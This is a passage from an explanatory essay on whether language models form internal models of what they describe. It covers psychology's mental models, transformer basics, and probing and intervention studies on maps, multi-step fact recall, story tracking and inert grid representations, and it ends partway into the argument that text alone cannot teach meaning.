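# Whether language models have internal models of the subjects they explain, and what this means for trusting their answers

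## What a mental model is, and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them to explain subjects such as photosynthesis and tax law. Researchers disagree about how language models produce these explanations. Some think they contain internal models, which are structured representations of parts of the world that the system uses to work out its answers. Others think they rely on a huge store of narrow rules and remembered phrasings. How much a reader should trust an explanation that sounds right depends partly on which view is correct.

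Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a second movable pulley makes a load easier to lift. A good answer would explain that a movable pulley hangs in a loop of rope, so two stretches of rope each hold up half the load. If the same rope also runs around a second movable pulley, four stretches share the load. Friction aside, the person then needs to pull with only a quarter of the load's weight, but has to pull in four metres of rope for every metre the load rises.

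That answer could come about in two ways. The language model might represent the rope, pulleys and load internally, so that adding a pulley to the representation changes the force it calculates. Or it might have learned the wording from the many textbooks that contain it, along with a rule of thumb such as "each movable pulley halves the force". Either would produce the same paragraph, but asking about a third movable pulley would distinguish them. With one continuous rope, six stretches share the load and the force drops to a sixth. If each pulley instead has its own rope, tied to the next pulley along, the force halves each time and drops to an eighth. The rule of thumb gives an eighth for both arrangements, which is wrong for the single rope.

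### Models in the head

The idea of an inner working model comes from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people predict events by thinking in three steps. They translate something in the world into symbols, derive other symbols from them, and translate the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can thus work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building a series of bridges to test. The model need not look like the thing it models, as long as it works the same way in the respects that matter. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings can try out several actions in the model before choosing one. Craik added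 that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

Anderson, Howe and Tolmie contrast two books titled *Mental Models*, both published in 1983. Philip Johnson-Laird's set out a general theory of reasoning, while the collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens dealt with particular subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

*Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) restates the general theory that people reason by building a model whose structure matches the structure of what it represents. Suppose someone is told that A stands to the left of B and B to the left of C, with D placed in front of A and E in front of C. They can picture the five objects and see that D is left of E, which nobody told them. The older theory held that people apply formal rules to sentences. If so, putting E in front of B instead should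 make the problem easier, because the proof needs one less step. Experiments found no reliable difference in difficulty. Problems did get much harder when the description fitted two layouts, as they should if people have to keep both in mind.

Gentner's tradition starts from what people know about a subject. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) defines a mental model as a representation of a domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction. People can often "run" a mental model to predict what will happen, such as whether water from a tipped glass will reach the edge of the table. These models can be wrong. A fair share of college students say that a ball whirled in a circle on a string will keep curving after it is released, and some still say so after years of physics. Other people turn a thermostat far up to warm the house faster, as if it worked like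 a tap. Novices may also explain a drying towel and a drying puddle in contradictory ways without noticing. If such mistakes don't show that people lack mental models, then errors and contradictions in a language model's answers don't by themselves show that it lacks internal models.

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, asked whether people who say that electricity "flows" think with a model of water or only borrow its vocabulary. Researchers now ask almost the same question about language models. The Gentners needed problems that people could not solve by word association, so they chose circuits with two batteries or two resistors, connected in series or in parallel. Imagining water helps people with batteries, because two water tanks side by side give no more pressure than one, just as two batteries in parallel drive no more current than one. But it misleads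 many people about resistors, which look like two obstacles however they are arranged. People who imagine a crowd pushing through gates find parallel resistors easy, since two gates side by side let more people through, but they find batteries hard to picture.

As Gentner and Gentner had predicted, people with the water picture did better on batteries, and people with the crowd picture did better on resistors. However, only 15 of the 36 students had used one picture consistently enough to count. A second experiment, in which Gentner and Gentner taught the pictures to 18 people, supported the prediction for parallel resistors. The crowd group got 93% of the comparisons of current right, against 58% and 70% for two groups who had learned versions of the water picture. The samples were small, but the design is still useful. If a person's answers come from a certain model, that model should produce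 particular successes and mistakes on problems the person has not met.

The evidence for pulleys is more direct. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews experiments in which people looked at a diagram of a pulley system and said which way a given pulley would turn. People took longer to answer when the pulley was further from the pulled end of the rope, and they looked at the parts that came before it in the chain of causes, not the parts after it. They seem to simulate the system one part at a time, even though the parts of a real pulley system all move at once.

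People do not always simulate a system to reason about it. Students who began a problem about a row of gears by imagining each gear turning soon noticed that neighbours turn in opposite directions, and then just applied that rule. Hegarty calls mechanical reasoning a hybrid of simulation, rules and analogies with familiar cases. In some tasks people have no model at all. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (National Research Council, 1987) describes computer users who printed their files by typing two lines of near-gibberish that they had learned by heart. This worked, but someone who has only memorised a command has little basis for deciding what to do when it fails, whereas a user with a model of the system can try out actions mentally first and explain why a command does what it does.

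### How a language model answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point, the vector for "load" is the same whether the text is about pulleys or laundry. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them based on the surrounding text.

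Most of today's language models are transformers, which are built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. In "the pulley squeaks because its axle is dry", attention lets the vector for "its" take in information from "pulley". Each layer does this many times in parallel, using separate attention units. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these units can specialise in different relations, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a text are called its activations.

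From the final layer the network derives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software picks a likely token and adds it to the text, and the network then computes the next one from the longer text. A 200-word explanation takes a few hundred such rounds.

The network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each part acts on the next, determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights by having the network compute a probability for each possible next token in a passage, then adjusting the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers repeat these adjustments over text that often runs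 to trillions of words. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, first with examples of requests and good replies, then with further training towards the kinds of reply that people rank highest.

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, often by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program can check. The working becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in producing every later token. Many chatbots also use tools. The language model writes a request for a web search or a calculation, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text. A chatbot that gives the right figure for the pulleys may have just fetched it from a web page.

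A system trained to predict the next word could still have internal models, because its training goal doesn't fully describe what it does. To predict the last line of a worked solution, a network might learn to do the sum, or it might learn a simpler pattern that usually gives the same line, since training rewards either method. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the training goal that such a system only predicts words. That conclusion also ignores post-training.

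### Standing knowledge and the case at hand

Psychologists have used "mental model" in two senses, and the difference matters for language models too. The first is standing knowledge of a subject, such as how ropes and pulleys behave in general. The second is a situation model, which a reader builds while reading to represent the particular case under discussion, such as a rig with two movable pulleys and one rope, whose loose end someone has just tied to the ceiling. Gentner describes Johnson-Laird's models as temporary sketches of the second kind, and cites evidence that standing knowledge shapes them.

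A language model would have to hold standing knowledge and a situation model in different places. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so standing knowledge has to be in them. A situation model, if there is one, has to be in the activations, which the network computes anew from the text it is given. Either can be wrong when the other is right. An answer may correctly state that the pull is the same all along a rope but miscount the stretches of rope in the rig the user described, or it may get the rig right but apply a false rule to it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) grants that language models may track who is doing what in a story, but sees little evidence that they hold causal models detailed enough to use as simulators.

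### Why correct answers do not settle it

A system can have a perfect record without having a model of its subject. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show how. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which cannot arise in a legal game. Someone can work backwards from the finished games to find the best move in each position, then save those moves in a list. A program that looks up the current position and plays the listed move will never lose.

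A second program has no list. At each turn it tries every legal move, follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. If both programs settle ties the same way, they always play identical games, but only the second runs a model of the game in Craik's sense. The first looks up its moves, and any understanding it embodies came from whoever compiled the list. A change of rules would reveal the difference, because if three in a row lost instead of won, the second program would need only one altered line while the first would need a whole new list.

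In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by finding each input in a giant database of possible exchanges. No language model literally works this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings just twenty tokens long, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word, but have limited room for memorising and produce text that was not in their training data.

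The serious alternative to an internal model is therefore a large collection of heuristics, narrow rules that give the right answer in many cases without representing why it is right. Mitchell recalls an image classifier meant to recognise malignant skin lesions. Malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them in the training photographs, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It did well on photographs like those it was trained on. Interpreting failures takes as much caution as interpreting successes, because a system can have an ability and still fail a test for an unrelated reason, such as confusing instructions.

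### Probes, interventions and altered problems

Researchers with access to a language model can read and change any of its activations, which gives them better evidence than scores on ordinary questions.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some fact from a model's activations. For example, researchers can give a language model many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", record the activations partway through, and train the probe to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to produce its output.

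To test whether a language model uses the information in its activations, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. In a 2022 study described by Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number (singular or plural). The model then got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

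Both methods can show that a program records the current position and uses that record, but not that it has any knowledge of why a move is good. The tic-tac-toe program with the list has no such knowledge, yet both methods would succeed on it. It has to store the current position to look it up, so a probe would find the position. If the stored position were changed, the program would play the move listed for the new one, so an intervention would succeed too.

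Researchers test for that missing part by changing the rules or the wording of a problem, or by posing a kind of case that was absent from the training data, and checking whether the answers change as they should. In one such experiment, language models learned only from sentences in which the subject and verb were side by side, yet they still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated the two. A rule like "agree with the nearest noun" would have failed there. The method is harder to apply to commercial language models trained on much of the internet, because outsiders can rarely be sure that a supposedly new problem was not in the training text.

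### What a reader carries over from people

A learner can't probe a model's internals and sees only its explanation. When a person explains something clearly, that is decent evidence that they understand more than they have said, because explaining is hard. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood how things like zippers and can openers work, and then to explain some of them in writing, step by step. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that people rated their understanding lower after writing than before. They had overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or recipes. Many people can't give such an explanation, and someone who can will usually be able to answer the next question as well. A language model has learned from a great many finished explanations of pulleys, so a clear explanation from it is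 weaker evidence of how it will handle the third pulley.

Readers still infer from one good answer that a model will answer related questions well. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on another question, and let them revise their prediction. Across nearly 19,000 such judgments, people revised their predictions in consistent ways, much as they would when judging a human expert. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the result on one didn't change people's prediction for the other, but someone who sees a model answer a college physics question well will expect it to get elementary mathematics right.

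People can misjudge a language model when its abilities don't go together as a person's do. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it handle the harder subject will trust it with the easier one, and may end up with more wrong answers than from a model that can obviously do only arithmetic. In their data, the largest models of the time, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them when mistakes had serious consequences, because a short exchange had left people overconfident. Those models are now old, but better models do not stop people from inferring one ability from another.

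*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people who overestimate how much a source knows may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and it lists AI among the sources that could contribute to this mistake. Someone who has just asked how pulleys work would have trouble noticing that the explanation is shallow.

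## The view that language models build models of what they describe

The case that language models work from internal models rests on a theoretical argument based on what training rewards, and on a growing set of experiments with language models trained on ordinary text. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether systems trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

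### The argument from prediction

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist. Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* transcribes it from a conversation at a conference in March 2023. Sutskever claims that to compress the correlations between words really well, a network trained on text has to learn something about the process that produced the text, even though on the surface it learns only which words go together. He said that text "is actually a projection of the world", and that a network therefore learns more about the world, including people's hopes and motives, as it gets better at predicting text.

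The need to compress data favours finding its causes. A century of tide tables for one harbour would fill a shelf, but the few oscillations that Lord Kelvin's tide predictor added together fit on a page. Someone who found those oscillations could calculate next year's tides as well as last year's, without memorising the tables. A language model cannot store most of its training text, so training similarly favours finding whatever generates the text.

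Sutskever put the point more strongly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that this is statistics, but argued that nobody can compress the statistics without working out what in the world creates them. He also thought a network might go beyond the people it learned from. If it had worked out how thoughts and feelings lead people to act, it could predict what someone wiser than any real person would do.

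In *Language Models as World Models* (2024), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas makes a similar argument about stories. On his account, a story is someone's report of a series of states that some world passes through. The rules of physics and social life, not those of language, limit what can happen next. The most reliable way to guess the next sentence is therefore to infer the current state from the text so far, work out what could follow, and put that into words.

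Both versions describe what excellent prediction would require. We can conclude less from them about a network that predicts well but imperfectly. A fisherman who knows only that high water comes about fifty minutes later each day can predict the tides tolerably well without modeling the oscillations that make them up. Whether training pushes a language model beyond rules like that depends on how much error they leave and whether the network can learn the better solution.

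### A theorem about recovering hidden causes

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, worked out conditions under which the argument from prediction holds. They suppose that hidden variables z produce the observed data x through some function, x = ψ(z). They say a network has learned a world model if its internal representation recovers z from x, apart from a simple change such as a different order. An older result shows that the data alone cannot guarantee this, because many sets of hidden variables fit the same data equally well. Zhang and colleagues overcome this by using the fact that neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

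To measure simplicity, they treat every quantity as a string of bits with values +1 or −1, which is how a computer stores it anyway, apart from the labels. Any function of such bits is a sum of products:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S ∏_{i∈S} x_i

Here S runs over all sets of bits, and c_S is the weight on the product of the bits in S. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product it uses. Reading off x₁ has degree 1, while checking whether two bits agree has degree 2 because it means computing x₁x₂. When a network computes in stages, the degrees of the stages add up.

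A small example shows why this could favour an internal model. Suppose the world consists of two hidden switches, z₁ and z₂, each set to +1 or −1. The data show the first directly, x₁ = z₁, but show only whether the second matches it, x₂ = z₁z₂. If a task depends only on the second switch, the network can solve it straight from the data by computing x₁x₂, which has a complexity of 2. Recovering both switches first has a complexity of 1 + 2 = 3, and using the second adds 1, for a total of 4. For n different tasks of this kind, the total complexity is 2n if the network solves each one directly, and 3 + n if it recovers the switches once and reuses them. Recovering the switches is therefore simpler when there are four or more tasks.

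Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both claims. For a single task, computing the answer through the hidden variables is never simpler than computing it directly. With many tasks, it becomes simpler overall, provided that enough of them get simpler once the network has the hidden variables. Next-word prediction plausibly counts as many tasks, since finishing a sentence about Peru's capital takes different knowledge from finishing one about why a boat sank.

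Having many tasks is not enough by itself, though. If the tasks are drawn uniformly at random from all possible functions of the hidden variables, every way of encoding those variables is equally complicated on average, so a preference for simplicity cannot favor one encoding over another. The main theorem therefore uses a slightly uneven draw. For each task, a limit k between 1 and the number of hidden variables is drawn at random, with every limit possible, and then a function of degree k or less is drawn at random. As the number of tasks grows without bound, the simplest overall solution recovers every hidden variable exactly, except that their order may change and their signs may flip.

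For some tasks, if training covers only some combinations of the hidden variables, the solution that computes those variables makes no errors on the other combinations, while the direct solution does badly on them.

The assumptions are demanding. The data have to determine the hidden variables completely, every combination of their values has to be possible, and the network has to find the simplest possible solution. The network must also sometimes, even if rarely, be asked for a hidden variable directly, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings don't need this. Its basic operations have to suit the problem too, because with the wrong ones the simplest solution can scramble the hidden variables. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a transformer some operations better suited to physics, and it predicted the paths of thrown and colliding objects better at speeds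 and sizes that were not in its training data.

Ordinary text falls short of the first assumption, since a page about a bridge leaves out most of what is true of the bridge. Language models do seem to have two of the theorem's ingredients, a huge variety of tasks and a leaning towards simple solutions. Experiments are needed to find out whether real language models have recovered anything.

### Looking for a map

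Networks trained only on board game moves give the clearest evidence that prediction can produce a record of a hidden state, but a game is much simpler than the real world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a similar record, a map of the world, from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens of text.

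The researchers collected six lists of names with known coordinates or dates. They fed each name to the language model, usually with nothing else, and recorded the activations at its last token. Then they trained a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the latitude and longitude or the date. They tested the probe on names it had not been trained on and scored it by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

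| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
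| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger language models. More flexible probes scored almost no better, so the activations hold the information in a simple form. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little difference, which suggests that the network computes a place's rough location whenever the place is mentioned. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

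Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that such a map could come from the probe rather than the language model. Suppose the activations contain only a marker for the country each town belongs to. A probe could learn from its training data that the marker for Japan goes with a certain latitude and longitude, and it would then put every Japanese town near the middle of Japan.

To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest Llama 2 model, this share was about 7% when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not. Chance would give 50%. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction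 from the centre but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the language model has its own layout, which the probe must learn to convert into human coordinates. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of regional markers, not tied to national borders, could give the same result.

### Geography from word counts

A more basic objection is that patterns of word use already reflect rough geography. Texts that mention Lyon also tend to mention France, the euro and the Rhône, and so do texts that mention Grenoble. Researchers had recovered the approximate layout of cities from word statistics long before today's language models. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of that work but discounted it because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found weak correlations.

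Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of world places and historical figures, using static word vectors instead of activations. These vectors summarise which words tend to occur near a given word. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Predictions from these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The words involved are sometimes easy to interpret. For example, the vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while those for western places are closer to "ucla" and "anaheim".

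Llama 2 with 7 billion weights did much better than the static method, at about 0.88 for places and 0.78 for year of death. Some of that gap arises because averaging the word vectors in a name cannot distinguish two places that share it. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each about one place or person, the static method rose to 0.79 for places, compared with about 0.9 for Llama 2 on the same items. For year of death the two were nearly level, at 0.80 and 0.82.

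Llama 2 still located places more accurately than the article vectors did. Half of its guesses fell within about 760 km of the right spot, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. But much of Llama 2's overall score comes from sorting places into the right country. Always guessing the average position of the places in the correct country would score about 0.96. Within countries, where a map would add information beyond the country itself, Llama 2's guesses correlated only weakly with true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The correlation for the simplest word vectors was about 0.05. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse than guessing the average.

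Barenholtz argues that a probe can succeed whether a language model has an internal model or just a rich set of associations, so researchers should report how word vectors do on the same items. He does not conclude that language models lack internal models, and his largest language model was ten times smaller than Gurnee and Tegmark's largest. Still, his results limit what can be concluded from the famous maps. The evidence shows that Llama 2 has a great deal of information about where places are, and somewhat more precision than word associations give. It doesn't show much ability to place two towns in the same country relative to each other, which is what a person would use a map for.

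### Changing a date or a place

Word vectors don't produce answers, so they can't be compared with a language model on interventions, which test whether changing a model's internal activity changes its answers. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama 2 whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence about a work that broke off at "was written in 19", fixed one of these neurons at different values, and found that this alone could change the decade the model predicted. They compared this neuron with nine others from the same layer. Switching off a neuron that tracked location made Llama 2 worse at completing passages about tropical climates.

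In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) studied how the smallest Llama 2 represents dates. He used a probe that doesn't assume dates lie on a straight line from early to late, and found that they lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. When he moved the activations along that curve, the years Llama 2 gave for well-known songs, films and books shifted towards the year he was aiming for. Using the same probe, he found that the activations for American places keep many individual states apart, which is consistent with either a map with regions marked on it or just a set of regional labels.

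*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Chen and colleagues made a similar change for place. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its correct coordinates, two language models got worse at completing a sentence about which country the city is in. The same paper objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so true answers about geography may be the wrong measure of their success. A fairer test would measure whether the change made them worse at predicting text.

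These experiments are strong evidence that language models use the information, but they don't show what form it takes. A language model that looked up the country from a regional label would also give a worse answer after someone blurred the label.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Explanations combine facts, so it matters whether a language model can combine facts internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas.

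Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features". Many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or being about to name a capital. The researchers traced which features raised the activity of which others and diagrammed how the model reached its answer. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and the Texas and capital-naming features together led to "Austin".

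The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude then gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude answer with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features in the original sentence. Claude answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places outside the fifty states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

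A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the text still contained the word "Dallas" and didn't mention California. However, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which ran alongside the two-step route and led to the same answer. They warn that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

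*ADAG* (2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, answers a similar question, with less clear results. Intervening on a group of features for the names of capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", with 93% probability, as one would expect if the model identifies the state first and then its capital. Intervening on the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 53%, and much of the remaining probability went to "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". "Austin" was still the most likely answer, perhaps because other features carried the same information or because the model used a shortcut like Claude's.

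The same method has produced evidence that a system trained to predict the next word can prepare words further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found features for the rhyme "rabbit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed how the second line ended, but changing them later had no effect. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

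These results support the view more than the maps do, because they show Claude combining separate pieces of knowledge, with an intermediate result that controls the final one. In an explanation of pulleys, the same process would let Claude use a correct count of the ropes to get a correct force. But finding a state's capital only takes a look-up, and two look-ups in a row don't amount to a model of how anything works. The swap would succeed whether or not Claude had such a model for other subjects.

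### Keeping track of a story

The facts about Texas were already in Claude's weights, but a situation model has to come from the text at hand. Andreas illustrates the difference with a short story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 continued Penny's speech with "He will get a top", and then had Janet promise to buy him one. The continuation stayed on topic and had the right person speak next, but it made no sense given what had just happened. Later language models handle this story, though Andreas said in 2024 that similar mistakes were not hard to find.

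In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas tested directly for situation models. They used BART and T5, two language models from around 2019 that are tiny by current standards. Some texts described beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour, mix and drain them. Others came from text adventure games in which a player opens doors and picks things up. After each text, they used a linear probe on the model's activations to predict whether statements such as "the second beaker is empty" were now true.

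The probe recovered the full state of a beaker about 75% of the time, but assuming that nothing had changed since the start was already right 63% of the time. In the adventure games, the probe recovered an object's full state between 95% and 97% of the time. It got every object in a scene right much less often.

Li, Nye and Andreas then took two versions of a text, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second, and copied the activations for the second beaker from the second version into the first. Neither version said that both beakers were empty, but the language model's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers more often than after either original text. Andreas thinks that the language models mostly keep, for each object, the latest things the text has said about it and what follows from them. That would be simpler than the picture of a changing scene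 that the term "situation model" suggests, but it would be enough to avoid draining an empty beaker.

A situation model also has to keep track of which facts go with which object. If Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Bangkok, a language model that registers only two people and two cities will mix up who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that sufficiently large language models from the Llama and Pythia families keep track of the pairs with something like numbered tags. The network adds one pattern to the activations for the first person and the first city, and a different pattern to those for the second pair. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the city whose tag matches his. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two people's tags and changed nothing else, the language models answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob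 in Paris.

Following a story is harder when its characters know different things. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They mainly studied a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The model gave each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance, and stored the markers for each combination together. To answer the question, it used the character's and container's markers to find the drink's marker, then used that to retrieve the drink.

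In some stories, one character could watch the other. The language model then created another marker for who could see whom, and used it to add the watched character's actions to the watcher's beliefs. When Prakash and colleagues copied these markers from one story into another, the model's answers changed as expected under their account. The stories all followed a few templates, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how well it works on less predictable text, such as a novel or a confusing email.

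There is similar evidence for physical layout. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a three-dimensional region of the activations that seems to hold the positions of objects. Researchers changed an object's position in that region, then asked the language model where the object was. It named the new direction in all 100 cases each for above, below and left, and in 79 of 100 for right.

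Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the activations of a much larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict which emotion a character in a story felt, even though the stories never named the emotion. Barenholtz could not get those stories, so he tried his word vectors on similar ones. He identified the right emotion out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Stories about grief evidently share a vocabulary even without the word "grief". Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that changing the emotion activations changes what Claude does, and there is no comparable result for word vectors.

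### Layouts that go unused

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that has represented a situation can also reason about it. They used situations that no training text could have described. They placed unrelated words on an invisible grid, four by four or five by five, and wrote out a long walk across it in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the model's activations for neighbouring words became similar, so the activations reflected the layout of the grid. They also used words arranged along a line.

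Four language models with public weights (three from Google's Gemma 3 family, and OLMo 2) were shown a walk between adjacent words in a layout, and could reliably continue it with a word that was next to the last one. When the same walk was in a user's message and the models had to give the next word in their reply, only a few tokens later, they struggled, even though the layout was just as clear in their activations. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning that a probe can find it but the model doesn't use it to answer.

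In a second task, several examples of a rule followed the walk, such as moving from each word to the one two steps below it, and the language model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the smaller grid, the four language models were right about 40% of the time. Some scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The activations represented the grid less clearly by the time the language models reached the examples.

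Reasoning models might avoid this problem by writing the layout down. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions, which were among the leading language models of 2025. Some did reasonably well with words on a line, but all failed on the grids. When the coordinates were in the prompt, both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly. When asked to describe the pattern behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the lenient grading didn't check where they put each word. Hints about the layout helped.

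Stronger reasoning models have since replaced the models tested, and some may now solve the grids. Outsiders also cannot inspect the activations of commercial language models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 and Gemini had no internal representation of the layout or had one and did not use it. But the result limits what the successful probes and interventions can establish. The texts in those studies state outright where Alice lives and which drink a character poured, and a beaker's later contents follow from a stated start and a few instructions, whereas the language model had to piece the grid together from hundreds of small steps.

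The difference matters in practice to someone asking about pulleys. A question that states which rope runs over which pulley, and where each end is tied, is like giving the language model coordinates. A question that leaves the model to work out the arrangement from a long account of what moved when someone pulled is closer to the grid.

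## The view that language models rely on many narrow rules

When Claude answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced Texas with California, it was combining two stored facts. Many researchers suspect that language models do little else. They think a language model stores an enormous number of pieces of information and narrow rules, and combines them well enough to look as if it had a coherent model of the subject. Some base this view on the limits of what text can teach, some on how networks store what they learn, and some on the lack of any stable record of what is going on. A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the others.

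### What an octopus could learn from a telegraph cable

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Training text contains many examples of e but none of i, so a network has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

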